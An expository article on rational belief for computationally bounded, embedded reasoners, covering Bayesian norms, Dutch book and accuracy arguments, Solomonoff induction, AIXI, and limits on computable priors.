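# Rational belief for reasoners smaller than their world

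## Bayesian reasoning and the reasoner it assumes

Bayesian epistemology is the theory of how strongly a rational person should believe things and how evidence should change those beliefs. Its core ideas go back to a paper by Thomas Bayes published in 1763, and it is now the best-developed account of rational belief. The theory assumes a reasoner that sees at once everything that follows from its beliefs, has already thought of the true explanation for whatever it observes, calculates instantly, and stands outside the world it is thinking about. Nothing physical could reason this way. People, animals and computers have limited memory and time, and each is a small part of the world it is trying to understand. What rational belief amounts to for such reasoners is still an open question, and most attempts to answer it start from the Bayesian picture and change part of it.

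### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. To state rules for credences, Bayesians start from a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual, and treat a claim as the set of possibilities in which it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. Probabilism covers credences at a single moment. They should obey the axioms of probability:

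- No credence is below 0.
- A claim that is true in every possibility has credence 1.
- If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

The probability axioms require more than they seem to. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so the credences in them must add up to 1. If one claim entails another, the second is true in every possibility where the first is, so it must have at least as high a credence. For example, a passenger violates the axioms if they are more confident that the train will be an hour late than that it will be late at all.

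The other norm, conditionalization, covers change. Suppose a car will not start. The driver's credence that the battery is flat is 0.2. She thinks the headlights would be dim with probability 0.9 if the battery were flat, and with probability 0.1 if the fault lay elsewhere. Multiplying out gives her credences in four possibilities:

| | Headlights dim | Headlights bright |
|---|---|---|
| Battery flat | 0.18 | 0.02 |
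| Fault elsewhere | 0.08 | 0.72 |

She tries the lights and they are dim. Conditionalization has her set the right-hand column to zero and scale up what remains. The surviving credences sum to 0.26, so she divides each by 0.26 and ends with about 0.69 for a flat battery and 0.31 for some other fault. Her credence before the evidence, 0.2, is her prior, and 0.69 is her posterior. The ratio between the two surviving possibilities is 9 to 4 both before and after, which is the point of the rule: dim lights are present in both, so seeing them gives no reason to favour one over the other beyond what she already thought. In symbols, with $E$ for the evidence and $X$ for any claim,

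$$Cr_{\text{new}}(X) = \frac{Cr(X \text{ and } E)}{Cr(E)}.$$

Bayes' theorem is the same calculation arranged for a hypothesis $H_i$ drawn from a list $H_1, \ldots, H_N$, where $Cr(E \mid H)$ means the credence in $E$ on the supposition that $H$ is true:

$$Cr(H_i \mid E) = \frac{Cr(E \mid H_i)\,Cr(H_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} Cr(E \mid H_j)\,Cr(H_j)}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis in the reasoner's hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses to which it gives some credence. With two hypotheses about a car, the sum is trivial to compute.

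Neither norm specifies which prior to start with. Seeing a hundred black ravens in a row raises the credence that the next one is black under some priors that obey the axioms, and lowers it under others. Subjective Bayesians accept all such priors as rational. Objective Bayesians want a further norm, usually some version of spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise, and they have long disagreed about its proper form.

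### Two arguments for the axioms

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 defended the axioms by connecting credences to bets. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim should find it acceptable to pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 that a new bridge will open on time and 0.6 that it will not. She values each ticket at 0.60, so she buys both for 1.20. Exactly one ticket will return 1, so she loses 0.20 whether or not the bridge opens on time.

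A set of bets like this, each acceptable by her own credences but together guaranteeing a loss, is called a Dutch book. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would instead have bought both tickets from her for 0.80, and she would have had to pay out 1. De Finetti's theorem is that any violation of the axioms permits a Dutch book. The argument also needs the converse, because a Dutch book would be no reason to change one's credences if everyone were vulnerable to one. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if the credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the matching prices guarantees a loss.

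The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the well-known objections at length. The person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek added that the same faulty credences also allow a sure gain, since she would have made 0.20 by *selling* both tickets at 0.60. He repairs the argument by assuming that she accepts every bet that is fair or better than fair by her credences. Even so, the sure loss is best read as a sign of an underlying fault, which Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded as a kind of inconsistency.

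Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argued that a norm about belief should not rest on an argument about money, and replaced loss of money with loss of accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 when the claim is true, or to 0 when it is false. If one set of credences is less accurate than some alternative in every possible situation, the alternative dominates it, and holding on to the dominated set is irrational. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. In the bridge example, one of the two claims is true and the other false, so credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total inaccuracy of $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whichever claim is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$, so she could have been more accurate without learning anything about the bridge.

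Joyce credits an earlier version of the idea to Roger Rosenkrantz, and later authors have generalized it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states that every set of credences that breaks the axioms is dominated by some set that obeys them, and that nothing dominates a set that obeys them. The theorem holds for any continuous measure on which each probabilistic set of credences has a better expected score than any alternative, when the expectation is calculated using that set. Ben Levinstein showed that this condition can fail if the importance of being right about a claim varies from one possible situation to another, in which case the argument fails too.

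Both lines of argument extend to conditionalization. David Lewis's version is a Dutch book whose bets are spread over time. In the car example, suppose the driver plans to move to a credence of 0.50 in a flat battery, instead of 0.69, if the lights turn out dim. Before she checks the lights, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 0.69 that returns 1 if the battery is flat, with her money back if the lights are bright. He also sells her, for 0.05, a ticket that pays 0.19 if the lights are dim. Both prices are fair by her credences, to the nearest penny. If the lights are bright, she gets her 0.69 back and has lost 0.05. If they are dim, the bookmaker buys back the battery ticket at her new price of 0.50. She loses 0.19 on that ticket and receives 0.19 from the other, so she is again down the 0.05 she paid for the second ticket. The argument applies to her plan for responding to evidence; if she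 had no plan, the bookmaker could not arrange bets in advance that guarantee her a loss.

All these arguments compare outcomes across the logically possible situations. Pettigrew points out in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) that this choice commits them to logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and believing every consequence of one's beliefs. A loss counts as sure if it happens in every logically possible situation, whether or not the bettor can tell which situations those are.

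### Programs and what they can compute

How far a physical reasoner can follow these norms depends partly on what mechanical procedures can do. A program is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out one step at a time. Some programs halt, meaning that they finish and deliver an output, while others run for ever. For example, a program that searches through the even numbers from 4 upwards, and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, halts only if there is such a number. A function is computable if a single program halts on every input and delivers the correct value or, where the value is a number with endless digits, an approximation as accurate as the user requests.

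Many clearly defined functions are not computable. Alan Turing gave the standard example in 1936: no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input. Suppose such a program existed, called Checker. It could then be used to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs Checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. Contrary loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, Contrary would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so Checker cannot exist.

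A program can meet a weaker standard by starting with the guess "does not halt", running the program in question, and switching to "halts" if it ever stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually correct, but while it remains "does not halt", nobody can tell whether it is correct yet. Mathematicians call a function limit computable if a program's successive guesses approach the function's values in this way, with no signal of how close the current guess is.

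In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing also proved that no program can sort the logical truths from all other sentences if the language includes "all", "some" and relations between things. So no program can compute credences that equal 1 for every logical truth and less than 1 for every other sentence.

Calling a problem computable also sets no limit on the time needed to solve it. For the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", a program that goes through every combination of true and false always halts. But for 140 independent beliefs, a tiny number for a person to have, there are $2^{140}$ combinations, a number with 43 digits. The example is the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* puts the time needed by an ultra-fast supercomputer at 20 billion years. That figure is for brute force. Not every set of 140 beliefs is that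 hard, and cleverer methods settle many much larger cases by exploiting their structure.

### What the picture takes for granted

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the classical reasoner as a man named Alexei playing a video game. He gets information only through the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly what each sequence of button presses would produce. He is therefore logically omniscient, since he can be uncertain about facts but never about what follows from them.

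Since he does not know which game it is, he must also keep every candidate in his head, including the real one. The assumption that the hypothesis space contains the process that actually generates the data is called realizability. Conditionalization cannot make up for a missing hypothesis, because it only multiplies credences and rescales them. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, and if every hypothesis on the list is false, their credences still sum to 1.

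The axioms and the updating rule place no limit on the time or memory Alexei can use to think. Yet a reasoner with credences about $n$ separate yes-or-no questions has to track up to $2^n$ possibilities. With 300 questions, that can be more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each credence is also a real number, which may have infinitely many digits, and all the credences must be exactly consistent with one another.

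Finally, Alexei is not in the game, so he never has to predict his own next thought or wonder whether the game might alter his brain. Demski and Garrabrant contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent, meaning a reasoner that is physically part of the environment it models and acts on. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and any model she does build has to include her. The assumptions thus tend to fail together, because being inside the world makes her too small to hold the true hypothesis or to work out most of the consequences of the false ones.

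### How one ought to reason, and how anyone does

Bayesian epistemology is a normative theory of how one ought to reason, whereas psychology studies how people in fact reason. A Bayesian can therefore say that people's violations of the axioms are no objection to them, just as people's breaking an ethical rule is no objection to the rule. George Miller's finding that short-term memory holds about seven items, which later work has reduced to perhaps four, describes one species and leaves open what anyone ought to believe. A practical approximation is a third kind of thing, a shortcut usually judged by how close it comes to the full Bayesian answer. For example, a mechanic might consider only the five most common faults.

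A common objection to the Bayesian norms is that "ought" implies "can", and nobody can satisfy them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians often reply by comparing their theory to a physicist's frictionless plane, a simple case to study first before adding the complications back one at a time. They have made some progress this way, for example with versions of probabilism that let a reasoner have no credence at all in claims it has not considered. Others treat the norms as an ideal and count reasoners as better the closer they come to it.

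The comparison with physics is only partly fair, because physicists add friction back to their models, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers of ideal rationality treat the idealized theory as final. Getting closer to the ideal is also not always an improvement. Suppose someone must post betting odds on a complicated sentence that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she has no idea which. The ideal credence is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. An intermediate value exposes her to a sure loss, while a blind guess of 1 might be exactly right. Yet 0.5 may well be more reasonable, since it reflects her evidence. A theory that justified this credence would be as normative as the Bayesian one, but would apply to a different kind of reasoner.

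## Solomonoff induction and its guarantees

The core Bayesian norms do not specify which hypotheses to consider or how much credence each should start with. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving more initial credence to those with shorter programs. His method, Solomonoff induction, is the most general form of Bayesian prediction and provides the strongest case for such prediction by a reasoner without computational limits.

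The task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. This covers a wide range of problems, because anything a computer can store, from weather records to video, is a sequence of bits.

### The universal prior

A universal machine can run any program that it receives as input. Solomonoff induction uses one that reads its program and writes its output strictly from left to right, never going back to erase. Imagine feeding it coin flips, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, instead of a program that somebody wrote. Usually nothing interesting comes out, but sometimes the flips happen to spell out a program that prints a pattern. The universal prior $M(x)$, also called the Solomonoff prior, is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes it as

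$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is the machine, $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$, and the sum runs over the programs $p$ that produce such an output. Each program ends at the last bit the machine had read when it finished printing $x$, so appending useless bits does not create new terms. The length of $p$ in bits is $\ell(p)$, and $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance that coin flips produce $p$. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024, and an 11-bit program half as much. To predict the next symbol after $x$, the reasoner conditionalizes as usual, so the probability of a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

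The preference for short programs need not be an extra assumption. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) starts by giving equal weight to all programs of some very large length. A short program can be padded to that length in more ways than a longer one, so its padded versions together have a larger share of the total weight.

$M$ is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print $x$ and then halt or run forever without printing more, so $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ add up to less than $M(x)$. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two interpretations of the missing probability, as the chance that the sequence ends or as a defect of the predictor. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that credences with this gap break the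 probability axioms and so permit a Dutch book. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 removes the gap, but the rescaled $M$ is harder to approximate.

There is a second formula for the same prior, which looks more like ordinary Bayesian reasoning:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Each $\nu$ is a hypothesis that gives every string $x$ a probability $\nu(x)$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for it. The hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those for which a program can produce rising estimates that converge to $\nu(x)$. $M$ is itself one of them, because a program can run all other programs side by side and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a total whenever one of them, $p$, prints $x$. The total never falls, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise.

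The two formulas agree up to a constant factor that does not depend on $x$, even though the first sums over deterministic programs and the second includes hypotheses about chance. This is possible because the first part of a program can be instructions for simulating, say, a biased coin, with the rest of the random input supplying the chance. The second formula uses a wider class than the computable probability distributions because a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, but no program can list exactly the computable distributions.

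### The bound on total loss

The case for using $M$ rests on one inequality. A mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. If a predictor $\nu$ has a $k$-bit program, its term in the mixture is $2^{-k}\nu(x)$. So for every string $x$, ignoring the constant factor between the two formulas,

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-k}\,\nu(x).$$

Mathematicians call this dominance: $M$ may give a string less probability than $\nu$ does, but never less than a fixed fraction of it.

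The next step turns probabilities into penalties. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, giving the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and giving it 1/4 costs 2 bits. Adding up log losses amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and the product of the successive predictions is the probability of the whole string. The total loss of $M$ on $x$ is therefore $-\log_2 M(x)$, and taking logarithms of the inequality gives

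$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \nu(x) + k.$$

Over the whole sequence, however long, $M$ loses at most about $k$ bits more than $\nu$.

Suppose a predictor with a 100-bit program gives a probability of 0.9 to what happens, a million times in a row. It loses 0.152 bits each time, or about 152,000 bits in all. $M$ loses at most about 100 bits more, or about 0.0001 bits per prediction. The same bound holds against every predictor with a 100-bit program, so nobody has to know in advance which one will do well.

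The inequality also limits mistakes. Suppose a $k$-bit program prints the sequence, and someone always guesses the symbol that $M$ makes more probable. When a guess is wrong, the symbol that appeared had a probability of at most 1/2, so $M(x)$ has at least halved. But $M(x)$ never falls below $2^{-k}$, the program's own contribution. The number of wrong guesses therefore has a fixed limit, as Leike (2016) observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, and here that limit is $k$.

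These bounds apply to total loss and are weak in the short run. Over 50 binary predictions, a bound of 100 bits on the excess loss is worthless, since someone who assigned probability 1/2 every time would lose only 50 bits. The bound also allows the whole excess to come from a single prediction.

The derivation uses only the fact that every hypothesis has some positive weight $w$, and doesn't require short programs to be more likely to be true. For any such mixture, the excess is at most $-\log_2 w$. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) concludes that the theory gives less support to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, than its advocates suppose. The weights still determine which predictors $M$ can match quickly. Since the weights cannot sum to more than 1, only a limited number of hypotheses can have large weights.

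### Does the world have to be computable?

The log-loss bound holds on every sequence because its derivation compares two probabilities for the same string without referring to a true process that generated it. Sterkenburg calls this kind of guarantee optimality and distinguishes it from reliability, which means that the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

Reliability requires the assumption that a computable process, possibly with some randomness, generates the sequence. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability that $M$ gives to a 0 and the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of these errors over an infinite sequence is finite. It is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the process, plus a constant. The errors must therefore shrink to zero with probability 1, so the predictions approach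 the true probabilities. The credences that $M$ gives to claims about the whole future also become accurate. For example, if a computable process never produces a white raven, the credence that all ravens are black approaches 1.

Some of these guarantees hold even when the source is not computable. Leike considers a coin whose bias is a number that no program can calculate. The true hypothesis is not in the mixture, but the mixture contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one, so $M$ still comes to predict the flips well. There is no such result for sequences in general. Sterkenburg notes that $M$ can fail to converge on the right predictions even when some hypothesis in the mixture does.

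The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, does not share the computability restrictions of statisticians. The log-loss bound is compatible with this, because it assumes that the competing predictors are computable, not that the world is. Demski and Garrabrant make this point in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models*, where they write that the assumption is that every possible *algorithm* is computable. If the world contains patterns that no algorithm can exploit, $M$ may miss them, but so will every computable rival. The guarantee is therefore only relative, and where all computable predictors do badly, the bound allows $M$ to do badly too.

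Rathmanner and Hutter would also defend the stronger assumption, on the grounds that every physical system we know of is computable. That may be right, but as Sterkenburg says, it is hard to evaluate.

### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds shows how much this can matter. Call an emerald grue if it is one of the first ten observed and is green, or if it comes later and is blue. Call it bleen if it is one of the first ten and is blue, or comes later and is green. Ten green emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Neth compares toy programs for two such sequences, and in an ordinary language the green one is shorter. In a language with grue and bleen as its basic instructions, the order reverses:

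| Sequence | Program in an ordinary language | Program in a grue–bleen language |
|---|---|---|
| Every emerald green | Print "green" for ever | Print "grue" ten times, then "bleen" for ever |
| Ten green, then all blue | Print "green" ten times, then "blue" for ever | Print "grue" for ever |

Both languages can express every program, so both correspond to universal machines. A reasoner using the first would expect the eleventh emerald to be green, but one using the second could expect it to be blue.

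The usual reply is that the disagreement is limited. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, which is a program of some fixed length, $c$ bits. Changing machines therefore adds at most $c$ bits to the length of the shortest program for anything and to the bound on total loss. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length, therefore prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Neth adds that two Solomonoff priors, once rescaled to make up for the missing probability, almost surely come to agree as data accumulate.

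This is a good answer for someone with endless data, because the difference per symbol between two fixed machines vanishes as the sequence grows. But anyone who has seen a certain number of emeralds has a fixed sequence, and for a fixed sequence a suitable choice of machine can make the difference as large as one likes. The invariance results therefore give no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

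Attempts to find a privileged machine have not succeeded. Markus Müller looked for machines that other machines can simulate easily, but Leike reports that the procedure does not converge on an answer. Requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averaging over all universal machines leads back to the same class of priors. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people instead agree on one convenient machine, which keeps the constants small. That may be enough for doing science together, but it does not show that someone with a different machine is irrational. In the short run, Solomonoff's theory therefore remains close to subjective Bayesianism.

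### From prediction to action

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory to an agent called AIXI. At each step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that take actions as input and produce percepts, with the same kind of weights as before. Write $\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ for the probability that this mixture gives to the percepts up to step $m$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_m$. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI's choice at step $t$ is an action that achieves the maximum in

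$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. For each possible history, the agent averages over the last percept and picks the best last action, then does the same for the step before, and so on back to the present. AIXI is therefore the agent that maximizes expected reward under a Solomonoff prior.

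The guarantees for prediction do not carry over to action, because an agent sees only the results of what it does. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a poor policy gets every third bit right. Leike constructs a universal machine whose prior gives great weight to environments where departing from this policy ends all future reward. As long as the policy earns something, AIXI judges departing from it too risky, so it never gets evidence against those environments. It gets only a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half, even though the true environment is in its hypothesis space. A bad choice of universal machine can therefore lose an agent almost all the reward it could have earned, whereas it adds only a fixed number of bits to a predictor's loss.

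The remaining optimality results for AIXI are weak. AIXI maximizes average reward when the environment is drawn from the Solomonoff prior, but that is little more than its definition. Hutter also proved that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike then showed that every policy has this property, because for any policy some computable environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives.

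A modified agent that uses Thompson sampling does better. It draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as would be best in that environment, and then draws again. Leike proved that its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation, but this can hold even if the agent has already fallen into a trap where every action is equally bad. The proof also needs realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis space. The true environment then keeps some share of the posterior, so the agent continues to draw it occasionally and act on it. Without realizability, low log loss on the percepts the agent received does not guarantee accurate predictions about the actions it did not take. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability.

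Both $M$ and AIXI are also computationally more powerful than anything they model. A program with a supply of coin flips can run any single environment, because it only has to produce the next symbol. Calculating $M$'s next prediction requires knowing which of infinitely many programs will eventually print a 0 and which a 1, and no program can work that out in general. The predictions are only limit computable: a program can make guesses that converge on them, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one. Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument of 1963 rules out any computable predictor with the same guarantees. Leike proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, although agents that come within any chosen margin of its expected reward are. AIXI's actions therefore come from a process that none of its hypotheses contains, which causes trouble as soon as it has to regard itself as part of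 the world.

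## What a computable prior cannot do

Any computable substitute for an uncomputable ideal will be worse than the ideal, however much time it has. Every computable predictor fails completely on some sequence that a program can print, and no computable credences can respect everything that follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

### Putnam's diagonal sequence

In 1963, in a volume on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Hilary Putnam showed how to defeat any computable predictor, meaning a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and returns a probability that the next symbol is 1. His method starts with a 0 and extends the string one symbol at a time, adding a 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2 and a 0 otherwise. The result is the predictor's diagonal sequence. A predictor that treats the data as tosses of a fair coin always answers 1/2, so its diagonal sequence is 0000...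 For a predictor that gives a probability of 2/3 to a repeat of the last symbol, the sequence is 0101..., a simple alternating pattern.

The predictor gave each symbol after the first a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step. After a million symbols it has lost at least about a million bits. Yet the sequence is computable, because the recipe is a program consisting of the predictor's code and a few extra lines. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the Solomonoff prior loses only about 10,000 bits on the whole infinite sequence.

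The recipe needs a small change because a program may calculate a probability to ever more digits without finding out whether it is exactly 1/2. Hutter therefore has the recipe use estimates accurate to within a small margin. Each symbol then has a probability of at most slightly more than 1/2, and the predictor loses just under one bit per step.

The diagonal argument does not contradict the Solomonoff prior's guarantee. No program can calculate the prior's predictions, so its diagonal sequence is not computable and falls outside the guarantee. Hutter proves that a limit computable distribution can dominate every computable one, but no computable distribution can. Likewise, no limit computable distribution dominates all the limit computable ones.

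Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* collects results showing that the failures extend well beyond a single contrived sequence. In one game, two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add as many symbols as they like, and the second player tries to keep the finished sequence out of a certain set. The set counts as small if a program could play her part and always win. Any program that always returns a guess of 0 or 1 can beat chance only on a small set of computable sequences. The second player wins by using Putnam's trick. On each turn she keeps adding whichever symbol the program does not predict, until its success rate falls below one third.

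A program can predict better if it sometimes fails to answer. Karlis Podnieks described such a predictor in 1975. After $n$ symbols it runs roughly the first $\log_2 n$ programs on a list of all programs, and looks for one that reproduces the data so far and supplies a next symbol. Each program can cause only one mistake, because the predictor drops it after a wrong symbol. If the sequence is computable, the predictor eventually runs a program that prints it, and from then on it always answers. In the first million symbols of such a sequence, it guesses wrongly at most about 20 times. On other data the search may never end, so Putnam's recipe can fail against this predictor, since anyone building the diagonal sequence may wait forever for a guess to contradict.

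Belot shows that computable Bayesians can learn whatever any computable learner can, but only by being less confident. For example, a reasoner could keep its credence in each symbol at 1/2 while a search like Podnieks's is running, then shift it slightly if the search succeeds, by less the longer the search took. These credences are computable because after enough time any shift still to come is too small to matter. The reasoner can favour the right symbol almost every time, but with a credence of perhaps 0.501, so it still loses 0.997 bits per symbol. Such a prior may also have to leave out something the reasoner knows, such as the fact that a program generates the data.

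### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer worries about the choice of universal machine by pointing out that the resulting priors converge, and worries about computability by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers:

1. An approximation that a reasoner can use must be computable, and it must obey the probability axioms, or it permits a Dutch book.
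2. By Putnam's argument, any such approximation gives probability 0 to some computable sequence.
3. Two approximations may give probability 0 to different sequences, because one can give positive probability to the other's diagonal sequence.
4. Two priors are sure to converge, by the lights of both, only if they give probability 0 to exactly the same claims.
5. So two approximations need not converge, even if they approximate the same Solomonoff prior.

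Suppose Anna treats the data as tosses of a fair coin, while Ben puts half his credence in that hypothesis and half in the hypothesis that every symbol is 0. Both priors are computable. After ten 0s in a row, Ben is 99.9 per cent confident that the 0s will go on for ever. Anna's credence in this is still 0, and no number of further 0s will raise it, so their disagreement grows towards the maximum as they see the same evidence. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives positive probability to the two becoming polarized in this way.

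A defender of Solomonoff's theory could restrict it to approximations that agree on which events have probability 0. These approximations would then converge, but they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. This would give up the theory's attraction, which was that it assumed nothing about the data beyond computability.

Another option is to say that the reasoner really has the uncomputable prior and uses the approximation only to estimate it. Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. Even if it could, the approximation would be a poor tool, because its estimates have no known margin of error.

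Subjective Bayesians can accept the conclusion. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of their view, thought that honest people who communicate freely might still disagree, and Neth grants that the argument creates no new problem for Savage. The argument rules out a prior that is both usable and free of substantive assumptions about the world.

A weaker guarantee still holds for any set of computable predictors that a program can list. A weighted mixture of them is also computable, and its excess loss relative to each one satisfies the usual bound. No such list contains every computable predictor, so the choice of list is a substantive assumption.

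### Computable Bayesianism

Several philosophers and logicians now study which parts of Bayesian theory still hold if credences must be computable. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026) presents this approach as a middle course between ideal epistemology and theories of bounded rationality. The philosopher Jennifer Carr had objected that bounded theories excuse some limitations, such as a small memory, but not others, such as implicit bias, and that only convention decides which. The limits of computability, by contrast, are the same for a person, a dog and a laptop. Lopez-Wild argues that a norm that no computable reasoner can obey is not a norm for real reasoners.

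Restricting credences to computable ones can also settle old disputes. Under the probability axioms, the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. Philosophers disagree about whether the same rule should hold for infinitely many claims. A person who gives credence 0 to each ticket winning an infinite lottery, but credence 1 to some ticket winning, breaks the infinite version of the rule. Lopez-Wild proves that, on a broad class of spaces, every computable probability measure obeys it. But the programme places no limit on time or memory, so a calculation that would outlast the universe counts as possible.

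By a classical theorem, a Bayesian must be certain that her credences will converge to the truth on any question that the whole infinite stream of data would settle. The streams on which convergence fails have total probability 0, but the theorem does not identify them. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, identify them for computable priors. Call a stream algorithmically random, relative to a prior, if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind that streams pass with prior probability 1. For a fair coin, one such test is whether the share of 0s approaches one half. The random streams are exactly those on which credences converge to the truth for a broad class of questions. On some of these streams, a program can calculate how much data is enough for a given accuracy. For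 a wider class of questions, Huttegger and colleagues construct a case in which every stream that allows convergence has some question for which no program can calculate this.

Agreement between reasoners works in a similar way. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* proves that two computable priors almost surely converge if they agree on which streams are random, and that disagreement on this leads to polarization. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (2026) goes in the other direction and defines randomness by the convergence of forecasts of the next symbol.

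These theorems make the exceptions less mysterious, and Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, use them to answer sceptics who doubt that convergence theorems matter philosophically. But randomness here is always relative to the reasoner's own prior. Anna's prior leads her to expect about half 0s, so a stream of only 0s is not random for her, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Belot has called Bayesians immodest for being certain of success even on problems where the streams on which they fail are typical in a topological sense. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, found several classes of problems where success is typical, but the charge still holds for some sufficiently complex problems.

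### Credences about arithmetic

So far the reasoner has only had to predict symbols. Scientific hypotheses need a richer language, since even a simple law of motion uses addition and multiplication. Putnam made two demands on an inductive logic, which assigns probabilities to the sentences of a language. The language should be able to express the hypotheses of empirical science, and the probabilities should be accessible, because he regarded an inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that the two demands conflict if the language includes arithmetic and "accessible" means computable.

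They start from a system that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. Its language contains arithmetic and some empirical terms, such as "the $n$th swan is white". Every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible sentences add up. A further rule, the Gaifman condition, covers general claims:

$$P(\text{every number has property } F) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(0, 1, \ldots, n \text{ all have } F).$$

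The rule looks harmless. If the numbers are the only things under discussion, a general claim about them is true exactly when all its instances are true, and Mercier and colleagues show that the rule then follows from the other two.

Probabilities of this kind cannot even be arithmetically definable, meaning that no formula of arithmetic can specify their values. Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability, and every limit computable function meets it. If a formula did define the probabilities, then "has probability 1" would be a formula that held of exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists, because it would let someone construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.

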